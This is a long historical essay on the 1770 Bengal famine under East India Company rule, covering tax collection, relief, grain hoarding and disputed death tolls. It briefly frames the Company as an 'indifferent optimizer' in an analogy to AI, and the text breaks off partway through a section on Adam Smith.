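# The Bengal famine of 1770 under the East India Company as a precedent for an indifferent optimizer

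## How the Company came to govern Bengal and how the famine unfolded

The Bengal famine of 1770 killed about one to ten million people in Bengal and Bihar, in eastern India. The English East India Company, a London-based trading corporation, had held the right to tax both provinces since 1765, and it kept collecting revenue through the drought and the deaths. Writers have since cited the famine as an example of an indifferent optimizer, sometimes in arguments about artificial intelligence. Jacob, in *The 1770 Bengal Famine*, describes the Company's rule as optimisation "of the wrong thing".

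An indifferent optimizer is an agent that pursues a goal effectively and gives no weight to the welfare of those it affects. A robot mower set to keep a lawn short will run over a frog in the grass because its instructions don't mention frogs. *But why would the AI kill us* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the machine "does not hate you, nor does it love you". *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) applies this idea to companies, arguing that their staff know what other people value but the company may have no incentive to act on that knowledge.

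### The Company and its servants

The Company was founded in 1600 and held a monopoly on British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its shareholders elected the Court of Directors, which governed it from London. William Dalrymple, a historian of the Company, writes in DT Next that the London office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century, and that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament held Company stock.

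The directors ran their Indian business by letter, and a letter took around six months to arrive. In the meantime, a President and Council at Calcutta made the decisions. The Company's employees, whom it called servants, worked under them. Many servants also traded inside India on their own account, so they could grow rich in a year when the Company did badly. The directors often complained about this.

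### From Plassey to the diwani

Mughal Bengal had two chief offices: the nizamat, which covered law and order, the army and criminal justice, and the diwani, which covered finance, taxation and civil justice (Morrisette 2010, *No Occasion for Coffins*, following the historian P. J. Marshall). From about 1717 a single ruler, the Nawab, held both.

In 1756 a new Nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta from the Company. Robert Clive brought a force from Madras, retook the town, and on 23 June 1757 met the Nawab's much larger army at Plassey. Indian bankers and merchants had already conspired with the Company to replace Siraj. One of his own commanders, Mir Jafar, kept his men out of the fight and then replaced him as Nawab. A second victory, at Buxar in 1764, confirmed the Company's military control, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

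The nizamat stayed formally with the Nawab. Under the resulting arrangement, which historians call dual government, the Company took the revenue and the Nawab's officials administered the country until 1772. Before 1765, the ruler who had to deal with a bad harvest also had the treasury. Afterwards, the Company had the treasury and the stronger army, while the formal duty to govern lay with a Nawab who lived on a Company allowance. W. W. Hunter, a British official who reconstructed the famine from Company records in *Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), wrote that the British public of the time thought of Bengal as "a vast warehouse".

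In practice, Muhammad Reza Khan, the chief minister at Murshidabad, the Nawab's capital, served both governments. He managed the revenue and the internal administration, with Indian officials and tax contractors under him. Richard Becher, the Company's Resident at the Nawab's court, supervised his work and reported to Calcutta. Harry Verelst presided over the Council there until 24 December 1769, when John Cartier, the second in rank, succeeded him.

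### Drought, prices and mass death

Lower Bengal had three harvests a year: a small crop of pulses in spring, a rice crop in September, and the main rice crop in December, which supplied about 70 per cent of the province's rice. The crops of 1768 partly failed, and prices were high by early 1769. That summer the rains were poor in the north and west but caused floods in the delta. The September harvest seemed good enough for the Council to promise rice to Madras. Then, in the same month, the rains stopped early and the main crop withered. One Indian official compared the rice fields around Bishnupur to "fields of dried straw".

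Reza Khan warned Verelst about the dry season on 18 September. On 30 September the Council wrote to London that it expected less revenue because grain was so scarce. Becher reported a great dearth at Murshidabad on 23 October. The directors got their first plain warning of famine in a letter of 23 November, with "universal distress for want of grain" expected and no relief for six months. Cartier signed that letter but Verelst did not, although he signed another of the same date. Hunter thought the omission was probably deliberate.

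Hunter partly excuses the Council's slowness on the grounds that local officers predicted disaster in many years and had a motive to do so, since collecting the tax in a hard season earned them more credit. That may explain some of the doubt in September, but it explains little after January 1770, when the Company's own supervisor in Bihar, James Alexander, reported that fifty or sixty people had died of hunger in the streets of Patna every day for ten days.

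By the end of 1769 rice cost about twice what it had a year earlier, and in 1770 it averaged about six times its 1768 price. Some rain in February let farmers plough, but the dry weather returned and the spring harvest was small. In April Alexander counted as many as 150 deaths in a day at Patna. The supervisor of Purnea, in the north, reported more than a thousand burials in his first three days there. People sold their cattle and ploughs, ate their seed grain, and tried to sell their children but found no buyers. Reza Khan wrote in May that the tanks and springs were dry and that fires had destroyed much of the grain left in storage in Dinajpur and Purnea.

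The worst months at Murshidabad were June and July. In June a rupee bought six or seven seers of rice (a seer is a little under a kilogram), and on several days the market had none. By mid-July a rupee bought three. Becher reported that in some districts the living had eaten the dead, and he put deaths from starvation in the city at more than 500 a day. Smallpox had reached Murshidabad by March, and it killed the reigning Nawab, Saif ud-Daula.

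Good rains came in June, too late to help anyone who could not last until the September harvest. Hungry people wandered from village to village in the rain, spreading the infections of the season, so disease remained widespread until the end of the year. In November the Council declared the famine over. By late December, with the main crop coming in, a rupee bought more than thirty seers at Murshidabad, ten times as much as in July.

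The famine hit some districts much harder than others. In April Becher named Purnea, Rajmahal, Birbhum and part of Rajshahi as the districts that had suffered most from the drought, and much of Bihar was in a similar state. No complaints of drought came from Dacca and the low country to the east, because the rivers had overflowed and watered the fields. The south-east had rice to export throughout the famine. Hunter argued that Bengal lacked the roads, boats and coin to move enough of it to the hungry districts. The Company did move some, and much of that went to the army.

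### Relief and the army's rice

On 23 October 1769, four months before it approved any public distribution of food at Murshidabad, the Council ordered 120,000 maunds (roughly 4,400 tonnes) of rice, a six-month supply for its troops. It wanted two thirds from Patna and the rest from Dinajpur and Purnea. It told its buyer in Dinajpur and Purnea to consider local needs, but Patna and Purnea both became centres of the famine.

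Feeding the garrison in Bihar was a particular problem. In January 1770 Shitab Rai, who governed there under the Company, was still waiting for 40,000 maunds of grain from Dacca and asked for haste, so that the soldiers would not eat the province's grain. In the spring the supervisor of Bihar asked the Council to send the whole brigade away, because the poor could live on what it consumed. The Council cited standing orders from London and the danger to European troops of marching in summer, and moved only two battalions and the cavalry. They went to Buxar, which Hunter placed in the middle of the worst-hit country.

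In February 1770, Reza Khan and Becher proposed six relief centres at Murshidabad that would give each person half a seer of rice a day. The Council approved a budget of Rs 87,000, of which the Company was to pay Rs 40,000. The other Rs 47,000 came from the Nawab, Reza Khan, the minister Rai Durlabh and the banker Jagat Seth. Reza Khan ran one of the centres at his own palace. The Company's letters, which Hunter printed in an appendix, also record distributions elsewhere.

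| Place and date | Relief | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Murshidabad, from February 1770 | Half a seer of rice per person per day at six centres; budget of Rs 87,000 | Company, Rs 40,000; Nawab, ministers and banker, Rs 47,000 |
| Calcutta, from April | 50 maunds of rice a day | Company, besides gifts from merchants |
| Burdwan, from April | 20 to 25 maunds of rice a day | Company |
| Patna, in April | More than Rs 300 a day | Company, besides gifts from army officers and the French and Dutch |
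| Rangpur, in September | Rice worth Rs 5 a day | Company |

Hunter put the Company's contribution to famine relief at £4,000, which has been widely misreported as about 4,000 pounds of rice over six months. He put the contribution from the Nawab's side at £4,700, and the letters give the same two contributions as Rs 40,000 and Rs 47,000, at ten rupees to the pound. By weight, 4,000 pounds of rice is about 49 maunds, slightly less than the daily distribution in Calcutta alone.

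Hunter made a different mistake with the same sum by comparing it with a population of thirty million, when the letters link the money to the poor in and near the city of Murshidabad. His estimate that the Company spent at most £9,000 on relief in all also looks low, since the payments at Patna alone would have cost about £900 a month. Even three times his estimate, though, would have been only about 2 per cent of the Company's net land revenue for the year, which was about £1.38 million. The Company also sold rice from Bakarganj, in the delta, at a profit of Rs 67,593, which its officials then set against the cost of the charity.

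The Council also banned rice exports and issued orders against hoarding, but it cancelled little of the land tax, and the Company's own employees were accused of cornering grain.

### The crisis of 1772–73

In 1771, London newspapers printed a letter about the famine from a Company servant at Calcutta, who described dogs and vultures feeding on the dead. According to Morrisette, the press at first worried most about the effect on the price of Company stock.

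The famine hastened the end of dual government. In August 1771 the directors resolved to put revenue collection directly under the Company's own employees. Warren Hastings, the new head of the Council, carried out the change in 1772, abolishing Reza Khan's office and moving the revenue department from Murshidabad to Calcutta. A committee toured the districts and leased out the right to collect taxes for five years. In Hooghly it preferred the large contractors who bid most. It also drew up a plan for new courts. In its November 1772 report to London, the Council presented the move partly as an economy and hoped it would save several hundred thousand rupees a year.

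The Company needed the money. On 8 June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in Company stock, fled his office and left debts of £550,000. His bank failed, another followed within days, and a credit crisis spread across Britain and into Europe. By autumn the directors were asking the government for help. Dalrymple, in DT Next, connects the Company's distress to the famine and the costs of a conquest that had turned ruinous. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, puts more weight on the mismanagement that nearly bankrupted the Company within a few years of taking on a province. The famine was at most one cause among several, since Fordyce's failure began with speculation in London and the Company also had warehouses full of unsold tea.

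Parliament could not easily let the Company fail because so many of its members owned Company stock. In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million, and the Tea Act allowed it to ship its surplus tea directly to America. In return, the Company had to accept the Regulating Act of the same year, an early attempt at state control. The Act named a governor-general and four councillors and put them in charge of the Company's government in Bengal.

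## Whether the Company's rule turned a drought into a famine

The rains would have failed in 1769 whoever governed Bengal, but historians disagree about how many of the deaths that followed were due to the drought and how many to the Company. Those who call the famine man-made mean that political or commercial decisions explain the deaths more than the harvest does. Bandopadhyay (2023), in *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces*, argues that the British caused the famine, but describes this as a minority view and says most scholars of the period think the Company neither directly caused the famine nor did much about it.

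### The rival accounts

Much of the evidence against the Company comes from its own correspondence. In the letters that Hunter printed, officials reported deaths alongside tax receipts. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), a popular history of the Company, blames the Company for enforcing the tax demand when it should have relaxed the demand. Bandopadhyay points to years of "neglect, rapaciousness, indifference, and ignorance" before the drought, and argues that the British afterwards blamed nature and Indian corruption, which let them refine their rule without questioning it.

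Bhambra (2025), in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*, compares the Company with the Mughals. Mughal emperors lived in India and spent its revenue there, while the Company answered to London. From 1767 the British government required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year, which helped cut Britain's land tax by a quarter. The payment was not reduced when the harvest shrank, and in the drought year it equalled about 30 per cent of Bengal's net land revenue.

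Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, argues that historians who blame politics overestimate what Indian governments could do with small revenues, poor information and little scientific knowledge of droughts. The paper is mainly about nineteenth-century famines. Roy mentions the famine of 1769–70 only briefly, saying that it followed two years of erratic rain and that smallpox made it worse.

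The general argument still fits Bengal in some ways. The Company had managed the revenue for only four years and had few trained administrators. As late as 1772, Warren Hastings complained that every district followed its own customs and kept its accounts in its own form. Hunter was angry at the Council, but he thought that no government could do much once a famine had begun in a country with so little transport. Still, ignorance is a weak excuse for the Company's conduct after January 1770, when the first counts of the dead arrived from Patna.

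Rajat Datta, who studied Bengal's grain markets, does not fully agree with either side. He places the famine in a series of food crises going back to the early eighteenth century. Many peasants depended on merchants to advance them grain between harvests. In 1769–70 the merchants stopped lending, while grain exports to other regions continued, so a family could starve even if it paid no tax.

Vinita Damodaran gives an ecological account. As Bhambra summarises it, people had survived earlier scarcities by eating what they could gather in forests, and British rule later closed many forests and commons to them. Most of these closures happened in the nineteenth century, so they help explain why later droughts became more dangerous but explain less about the famine of 1770, which came five years after the Company took over the revenue.

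### Did the Company keep taxing a starving country?

On 25 January 1770 the Council told the Company's directors that it had allowed the tax contractors of one district, Burdwan, to hold back 250,000 to 300,000 rupees, which they would have to pay with the next year's rents. Accounts of the famine often say that John Cartier proposed that month to cancel about 7 per cent of the tax, and dropped the idea ten days later because the money was still coming in. The Council's letters support only part of this account. The 7 per cent figure comes from comparing the sum held back in Burdwan with the district's revenue in 1787.

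On 4 February the Council reported that it had "not yet found any failure in the revenue". It added that it could not justly insist on full payment from people who lived from harvest to harvest. Nothing in Hunter's extract from that letter withdraws the Burdwan concession. A year later, with many cultivators dead or gone, the Council agreed to write off Rs 82,180 of the postponed money. Hunter believed Burdwan eventually paid even this, because its Raja wrote in May 1771 that he had collected the revenue "without balance".

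Elsewhere, too, the Council preferred to postpone taxes rather than cancel them. In the accounts it received in September 1770, the tax cancelled across Bengal came to about Rs 800,000, roughly 5 per cent of the year's demand.

In April 1770, in the middle of the famine, the Council put the tax back to its normal level. On Reza Khan's advice, it set the demand for the coming year at Rs 1.52 crore (a crore is ten million), almost exactly the same as the previous year's original demand. The best-known charge against the Council is that it raised the tax by 10 per cent, and many retellings imply that this took the tax above its normal level. Hunter got the 10 per cent by comparing the new demand with the Rs 1.38 crore that the Company had actually collected the previous year, which leaves out the tax it had cancelled and the tax still owing.

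The decision was still harsh, and the Council admitted it had only "some faint hopes" of getting the money. Reza Khan's part in it is hard to judge. In December 1769 he and Shitab Rai had proposed taking the tax as a share of what each peasant grew, and the Council did not reply. In June 1770 he wrote that he could not collect the rest of the old year's tax without ruining the cultivators. He also depended on the Company for his position and stressed his diligence as a collector in his letters to it, so his advice is weak evidence that the country could pay.

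On 3 November 1772 Hastings and his colleagues sent the directors a letter, written mostly by Hastings, that gave the net revenue collections for four years. The Bengal revenue year began in April.

| Year | Net collections (rupees) | Change from 1768–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 1.53 crore | |
| 1769–70, the drought | 1.31 crore | 14% lower |
| 1770–71, the year of most deaths | 1.40 crore | 8% lower |
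| 1771–72 | 1.57 crore | 3% higher |

Hastings's figure for the drought year is lower than the Rs 1.38 crore in the Council's earlier letter, so the accounts are not exact. They still show clearly enough that collections fell in the drought and then rose in the year when the most people were dying. The Company collected about 92 per cent of what it had demanded that year. Bihar, which kept separate accounts, paid nearly 11 per cent more in 1770–71 than in the year before.

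The table also shows two errors in Bhambra. The Company collected more in 1768–69 than in 1770–71, the year Bhambra says exceeded all previous ones. The rise of Rs 25,77,428 that Bhambra gives for the city of Murshidabad is the difference between the 1769–70 and 1771–72 totals for the whole revenue department based there.

Hastings wrote that revenue had not fallen with the population, as one would have expected, because of "its being violently kept up to its former Standard". The main method, he thought, was the najai, a levy on surviving villagers to make up the tax of neighbours who had died or fled. People hardly noticed this old custom in ordinary years, when it discouraged villagers from running away and stopped collectors from using deserted land as an excuse. After the famine it fell hardest on the villages that had lost the most people. It had no fixed rate, so the local tax collectors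 decided how much a village had lost and how much the survivors owed, and they could add charges of their own.

The government had not formally sanctioned the najai, but the Council's continued demand for the same total revenue was enough to make collectors levy it without an order from Calcutta.

Other reports describe similar pressure. In Bishnupur, cultivators normally paid their rent in rice. When the crop failed, the collector made them pay in money at three rupees a measure, although the price in earlier years had been one rupee. Many fled. In February 1771 the Raja of Dinajpur asked for relief after paying about Rs 1.2 million of the Rs 1.37 million demanded. The revenue board replied that he would lose his territory unless he helped it collect the full amount.

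Hastings had a motive to make the old system look bad, since he had just replaced it. But he was telling his employers that their income had been collected by force, and district reports had described the same thing before he took office.

Land revenue collections rose by only about 30 per cent in the Company's first few years, which makes it implausible that the Company raised the tax from 10 per cent of the crop to 50 per cent, as is popularly claimed. A fivefold rise in the rate should have raised revenue roughly fivefold. The implausible part of the claim is the starting figure of 10 per cent. Some peasants may well have paid half their crop or more. In January 1770 James Alexander, the supervisor of Bihar, ordered that the government take 25 seers of rice out of every 40, though the Council told him to apply the rule only to a limited extent.

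The revenue records show that the Company put its income ahead of what people could afford to pay, but not how many people the tax killed. The najai was levied on people who had outlived their neighbours, so it helps explain the ruin after the famine as much as the deaths during it. A tax paid in money also leaves the grain in the province, although it forces peasants to sell grain they might have eaten or sown.

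### Who controlled the grain?

In February 1770 Becher reported that Europeans and their Indian agents were buying up rice before it reached the market. He asked the Council to stop them from buying in the districts that fed Murshidabad until after August. Reza Khan made similar accusations. According to the complaints, the agents stopped boats, set their own prices and made peasants sell even the seed for the next harvest.

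The directors were furious when they read this. In August 1771 they asked why the Council had held no inquiry and why it had rejected the one specific remedy Becher suggested. They suspected "persons of some rank in our service", because nobody else could have prevented an investigation. Nobody was ever publicly named. Reza Khan, one of the accusers, was the only high official tried over the grain trade, and he was cleared. Company servants therefore probably profited from the shortage, but nobody can say how much grain they held.

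The army's purchases are easier to measure. The 120,000 maunds of rice that the Council ordered for its troops would have given about 53,000 people the Murshidabad relief ration for six months. That was a large amount for the few districts that were to supply it, but too small to explain a famine across two provinces. The army kept buying after the worst was over. In October 1770 the supervisor of Purnea complained that an army officer had sent armed sepoys (Indian soldiers) to buy grain there for troops in another district, although exports from Purnea were banned.

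Some critics have blamed the Company's regulations instead. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the drought would probably have caused a severe dearth anyway, but that restraints the Company's servants put on the rice trade "contributed, perhaps, to turn that dearth into a famine". He could have meant private monopolies or official controls, and he disliked both.

Hunter argued that the Council's orders against hoarding kept the price down in the early months, when a high price would have made people eat less and saved grain for the summer. Rice then cost about three farthings a pound, half its price in the early months of the 1865–66 famine. He also argued that the orders kept respectable merchants out of the trade, since they could not build up a stock without risking prosecution. In 1866 the government published grain prices every week instead, and merchants carried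 food to most of the districts that needed it.

This argument assumes that hungry people had money. In September 1769 the Company's treasury at Calcutta held only £3,482, and trade was stopping for lack of coin. Higher prices in the autumn might have made the stock last longer, but the poorest would have gone hungry sooner. In November 1770 the supervisor of Purnea pointed out that Calcutta had been well supplied during the famine while the places that sent the grain were almost destitute. This is closer to Datta's account, in which food went to the people who could pay for it. Both the monopolies and the regulations probably made things worse in some districts, but without figures for private stocks there is no way to tell which did more harm.

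### Had earlier rulers done better?

Bhambra writes that Mughal governments commonly responded to shortages by excusing cultivators from taxes, fixing a fair price for grain, banning exports, opening kitchens, giving people paid work and keeping granaries. A Mughal court writer described taxes as the "wages of protection", so a ruler who collected them owed something in return. Bhambra also quotes the historian Irfan Habib, who found "no serious famine on record" in Bengal for the whole Mughal period, even after the bad harvests of the 1730s.

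Hunter partly supports this. He wrote that poor harvests at the time commonly led to temporary remissions and loans to cultivators. In 1769–70 local officials kept proposing them, but the Council granted very few. Shitab Rai wanted to set aside about Rs 200,000 for the poor of Bihar, more than double Hunter's estimate of the Company's total relief spending. Alexander could not approve the money, which a governor who controlled his own treasury could have spent without asking.

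The Nawabs also spent most of the revenue inside Bengal. Hastings thought even the money their officials stole had been useful, because it stayed in circulation.

But he wrote that the Nawabs took what they could from the great landholders and left them free to plunder everyone below. The najai was part of the system the Company inherited. Mughal relief did not always work either. In 1630–32, at least four million people died in Gujarat and the Deccan, in western and central India, after drought, locusts and floods. Bhambra accepts that Mughal measures were not always effective but argues that rulers recognised relief as a duty.

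Bengal may also have had a severe famine before 1765 that left little trace, since Roy dates detailed records of Indian famines only from the mid-nineteenth century. Hunter describes one possible case, the sudden emptying of the old capital of Gaur around the time of the Mughal conquest, which he attributed to disease that probably followed a famine. The drought of 1769 may also have been unusually severe. The Council wrote that the oldest inhabitants could not remember anything like it.

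The Company used some of the measures on the Mughal list, including the export ban and free food, but it largely left out tax relief and built up grain stocks mainly for its troops. That difference is well documented, but we can only guess whether a Nawab with full control of the revenue would have saved most of the people who died.

### Famines outside the Company's territory

In 1783–84 the crops failed across a wide area of northern India. The resulting famine, known as the Chalisa, came close to the Company's lands but, as Roy puts it, "did not exactly penetrate these". The Chalisa and the famine of 1630–32 were both severe and both happened under Indian rulers, which counts against the claim that only Company rule could produce a famine on this scale.

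The comparison cannot clear the Company of blame, because a famine under one government does not prove that another government handled its own well. It also cannot show that the Company had improved by 1783 if the worst of the crop failure was outside its borders. In the same decade, floods destroyed the crops of Sylhet, a district in the Company's part of Bengal. According to Hunter, a third of the people died even though boats could reach the district.

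A more useful comparison is between two droughts under roughly the same government but with different transport. The British ruled north-western India during the droughts of 1837 and 1860–61, and their officials judged that both had destroyed similar shares of the crop. In 1837 two large towns lost 1,200 people a day. By 1860 there were railways and better roads, merchants had money to buy grain elsewhere, and Hunter reported a much milder result. This supports Roy's view that trade costs and state capacity mattered a great deal. Yet Roy also blames officials in Orissa for worsening the famine of 1865–67 by repeatedly refusing to import food, so his explanation still allows for harm from bad decisions.

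Poor transport also explains much of the failure to move the south-east's spare rice in 1770, but the Council could have cancelled part of the tax demand without moving any grain. The dissertation *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine* goes further and argues that the revenue system itself disrupted the distribution of relief.

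## How many people died

Nobody took a census of Bengal before the famine or counted the dead after it. The most common estimate, ten million people or a third of the population, goes back to three remarks that Company officials made between 1770 and 1772. Two of those remarks described only the worst-hit places.

### Where ten million came from

The first estimate of a third comes from the Council at Calcutta, in a letter of 9 May 1770 to the Court of Directors in London that Hunter printed. Popular accounts often credit it to the directors. The Council reported that "above one-third of the inhabitants have perished" in the single district of Purnea. It added that the misery was equal in other parts but gave no number for them. It probably relied on Ducarel, the supervisor of Purnea, who believed that more than half the cultivators on the district's high, sandy soils were dead.

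On 2 June Becher wrote from Murshidabad that six people in every sixteen had died. His figure covered only "those provinces that have most suffered".

In a letter of November 1772, Hastings reported "the loss of at least one-third of the Inhabitants" across the whole of Bengal, but he did not explain how he knew. Hunter believed that Hastings had made searching inquiries across a large part of the province, but Hastings himself described a shorter trip, to Krishnanagar and Kasimbazar in central Bengal. He returned to Calcutta in September, while three of his colleagues went on to Dacca, which the drought had spared. The word "loss" could also include people who had left. Still, Hastings had no obvious wish to exaggerate, since in the same letter he complained of writers who used every art of language to stir up anger against the Company's servants.

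In 1868, Hunter turned these fractions into an estimate of ten million deaths. He first quoted the May letter correctly, as a statement about Purnea. Eight pages later he wrote that officials had calculated that a third of "the population" had disappeared, and in the same sentence he left out that Becher was describing only the worst-hit provinces. Ducarel had predicted that half the cultivators in his district would die of hunger, and Hunter later wrote that half of all cultivators had died.

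Hunter based the size of the population on estimates from about 1790, which put the survivors at 24 to 30 million. These do not fit his total well. If a third of 30 million people had died, the remaining 20 million would have had to increase by a fifth in twenty years to reach even the low estimate of 24 million. Yet Hunter also believed that the population kept shrinking for fifteen years after the famine.

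Many later writers repeated the result. Vinita Damodaran's 2014 essay on the famine follows Hunter's wording closely but does not limit the claims to Purnea and the worst-hit provinces, as he did. Amartya Sen wrote in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the best estimates pointed to ten million deaths, and the Environment & Society Portal, a reference site, gives "as many as ten million". Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, a summary of doctoral research, puts the toll at about ten million. The abstract of Borah's finished dissertation, *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, mentions the loss of population but gives no number.

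Dalrymple, writing in DT Next in 2026, prefers "perhaps a fifth" of the population, which would be six million out of thirty million. P. J. Marshall had already listed a fifth among the conjectures, and thought nobody could ever know the true proportion.

### The case for a lower figure

Rajat Datta argued in *Society, Economy and the Market* (2000) that the old figures were inflated, and put deaths at about 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. Those percentages imply a population of 24 to 30 million, the same range Hunter used, so he and Datta disagree much more about the share of people who died than about the size of the population.

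Geography supports Datta, because a death rate from Purnea cannot be applied to a whole region whose south-east had surplus rice. If, for example, a third of the people died in districts that held 12 to 15 per cent of the population, and hardly anyone died elsewhere, the total would be about 1.2 million deaths.

Occupation also affected who died. Datta found that spinners and weavers made up between a third and half of the dead in Malda and Purnea. The Company bought cloth and silk, so its officials had a particular reason to notice these workers' deaths, and their reports may make such deaths look more typical than they were.

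The demographer Tim Dyson, in *A Population History of India* (2018), calls ten million deaths "barely credible". He gives no total of his own, but adds that on Datta's assessment even five million may be too high. He points out that no significant part of Bengal had any population data, that many Company administrators seldom left Calcutta, and that the few local reports of deaths covered small and untypical populations. Becher and the district supervisors lived near the famine, but none of them could have surveyed a whole district, and the Council could not check what they sent.

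Dyson also argues that officials mistook flight for death. Bengal's cultivators moved often, and many abandoned their villages when food ran out. Hunter's documents support this. The Raja of Burdwan reported in November 1769, before most of the deaths, that peasants were leaving in large groups. Some people from Purnea went to Nepal. A tax collector who found an empty house lost the rent whether the tenant had died or left, and officials often wrote of death and desertion together.

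Burdwan has a rare figure for deaths and flight combined, because the Council agreed to write off Rs 82,180 in rent owed there by people who had died or fled. That was 27 per cent of the Rs 300,000 in rent that had been postponed. The historian Eugene Irschick thinks that mortality in the district was not severe and that those who left came back or were replaced. The people who had postponed their rent were probably worse off than their neighbours, so the share of all tenants who died or fled was probably smaller.

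Births also fall during a famine, which reduces the population without anyone dying. If thirty million people normally had about 1.2 million children a year, one year at half that rate would leave 600,000 fewer people, half of Datta's death toll.

Dyson's last objection is that ten million deaths would have required the annual death rate to rise by at least 500 per cent. Nobody knows the normal rate in eighteenth-century Bengal. Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, cites Dyson's figure of 41.2 deaths per 1,000 people a year for northern India in the 1890s, a decade that included famines. At that rate, a population of thirty million would have had about 1.24 million deaths in a normal year. The table adds the famine deaths to this number and assumes they all happened within twelve months.

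| Famine deaths | Share of 30 million people | Total deaths compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (Datta) | 4% | 2 times |
| 5 million | 17% | 5 times |
| 6 million (Dalrymple's "fifth") | 20% | 6 times |
| 10 million (Hunter) | 33% | 9 times |

Ten million deaths would therefore mean a rise of about 800 per cent. Spreading them over eighteen months brings the rise down to about 540 per cent, so Dyson's "at least 500" is a cautious estimate.

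A death rate nine times the normal rate is possible in one starving district but much harder to believe across Bengal and Bihar together, because large areas escaped the worst of the famine. If ten million of the thirty million people lived in places with almost no famine deaths, half of the other twenty million would have had to die for the toll to reach ten million.

### The case for a high toll

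The best evidence on the other side comes from the supervisors of the worst districts. In December 1770 Ducarel wrote that, according to attested accounts from the subdivisions of Purnea, nearly 200,000 people had died there. One subdivision that had contained more than 1,000 villages now lay waste for lack of inhabitants, and much of the town had turned into jungle. In February 1771 the supervisor of Birbhum reported that many hundreds of villages in the east of his district were empty, and that even in the large towns fewer than a quarter of the houses were occupied. Another official found only five survivors among 150 lime-workers.

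Ducarel's number is difficult to reconcile with Datta's total. If the 200,000 dead were a third of Purnea's population, the district had about 600,000 inhabitants, or 2 per cent of thirty million. Purnea would then account for a sixth of Datta's 1.2 million deaths, leaving a million to cover Rajmahal, Birbhum, Rajshahi, Murshidabad and most of Bihar. Even at half Purnea's death rate, a million people would have died in a population of six million, and those places probably had more inhabitants than that.

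This evidence makes a toll of several million more likely than either 1.2 million or ten million, but it is not proof. Local landholders may have exaggerated their losses in the hope of paying less tax, and Ducarel added "be it more or less".

The city counts are not much help in estimating the total. The worst rate that Becher reported, 500 deaths a day in Murshidabad, would come to 45,000 over three months. If a million or more people died, most of them must have lived in villages, where nobody counted the dead.

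According to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, the Bengal famine of 1943–44 killed more than two million people out of a population of roughly sixty million. Datta's estimate would mean that the famine of 1770 killed only a slightly larger share of the population, even though the main rice crop had failed across much of the region and there were no railways to bring in food.

The land also took years to recover. In 1773 the Council was looking for ways to attract settlers from neighbouring states. In 1776 Philip Francis, one of the four councillors named in the Regulating Act, wrote that so much land lay waste that "the peasant must be courted". Landlords offered low rents to draw away each other's tenants.

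Landlords' competition for tenants is better evidence of population loss than the empty villages. If peasants had only moved around inside Bengal, some landlords would have lost tenants while others gained them, but Francis described a general shortage. Many people must have died or left Bengal. His remark doesn't show how many did each, and the Council's plan to attract settlers suggests it thought people could move into Bengal as well as out.

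John Shore, who had arrived as a young official at the start of the famine, thought by about 1789 that the country was only half-populated and that a third of its land was waste. This is weaker evidence for the death toll in 1770, because nobody had measured how much land was waste before the famine, and another famine followed crop losses from a cyclone and a shifting river in 1787–88.

### What the toll means for the tax burden

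Estimates of how heavily the Company taxed survivors of the famine depend on the death toll. By Hastings's figures, net collections in Bengal rose about 3 per cent between 1768–69 and 1771–72. If a third of the taxpayers had died, each survivor paid on average about 55 per cent more (1.03 divided by 0.667). Hastings also deducted about Rs 393,000 from the 1771–72 total for unavoidable losses, which reduces the rise to 0.5 per cent.

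| Taxpayers lost | Extra tax per survivor | Extra tax after Hastings's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% | 5% |
| One fifth | 29% | 26% |
| One third | 55% | 51% |

An increase of half would have ruined people who had just sold their cattle and eaten their seed. An increase of 7 per cent might have been bearable in a good year, and with so small an increase, deaths alone would not explain why Hastings thought the revenue had been kept up by violence. The survivors' poverty and the number of people who had fled might each explain it.

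The calculation assumes that taxpayers died at the same rate as everyone else, that they all paid the same amount, and that none of them left. The last assumption matters most, because under the najai a neighbour who fled left the same debt as one who died. Even if Datta is right about the deaths, the burden on those who stayed could have risen by much more than 7 per cent.

The large harvest of 1772 also made grain so cheap that cultivators had to sell more rice for each rupee of tax and had trouble raising the money. Net collections leave out whatever the local collectors kept for themselves. The table is therefore a guide to how much the death toll matters, not an estimate of what any peasant paid.

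The Council's beliefs about the death toll in 1770 matter more for judging its conduct than the true toll does. It continued to seek a normal year's revenue from Bengal after telling London that more than a third of Purnea's people were dead.

### Records that could narrow the range

In *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, Tumbe (2020) uses burial records from Calcutta's South Park Street cemetery to study mortality. These records could show whether disease in the city was unusually bad in 1770, but the cemetery was for Europeans, who were among the least likely to starve.

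Village rent records would be more useful for estimating the deaths. Hunter wrote that country people preserved details of each field's crops and rents for the past century, even when they had forgotten the rest of their history. Hastings's committee drew up new valuations in 1772, and collectors who levied the najai had to estimate how many people each village had lost. Where such records survive from both before and after the famine, historians could compare the tenants' names in each village and count how many had disappeared. They would need to include the east as well as Purnea and Birbhum to avoid repeating the mistake of judging the whole region by its worst districts.

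The missing names would still include the names of people who had moved. Records of new arrivals in eastern Bengal, Nepal and Awadh (the independent state to the north-west) could help distinguish them from the dead.

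## The famine as an example of a ruler indifferent to its subjects

In two passages of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith gave a theory of why a trading company would govern as the Council at Calcutta did in 1770. Both passages describe rulers who have little reason to care what happens to their subjects, though neither mentions the famine.

### Smith on merchants as rulers

In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith began by arguing that rulers gain when their people produce more, because they live on a share of what is produced. He thought this was especially true in Bengal, where most of the revenue came from land. Rent depends on the size of the crop and the price it fetches, so a sensible ruler would let anyone trade and let goods move freely between districts.

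A merchant company wants to buy cheap and sell dear, which gives it nearly the opposite interests.

| | Company's interest as ruler | Company's interest as merchant |
|---|---|---|
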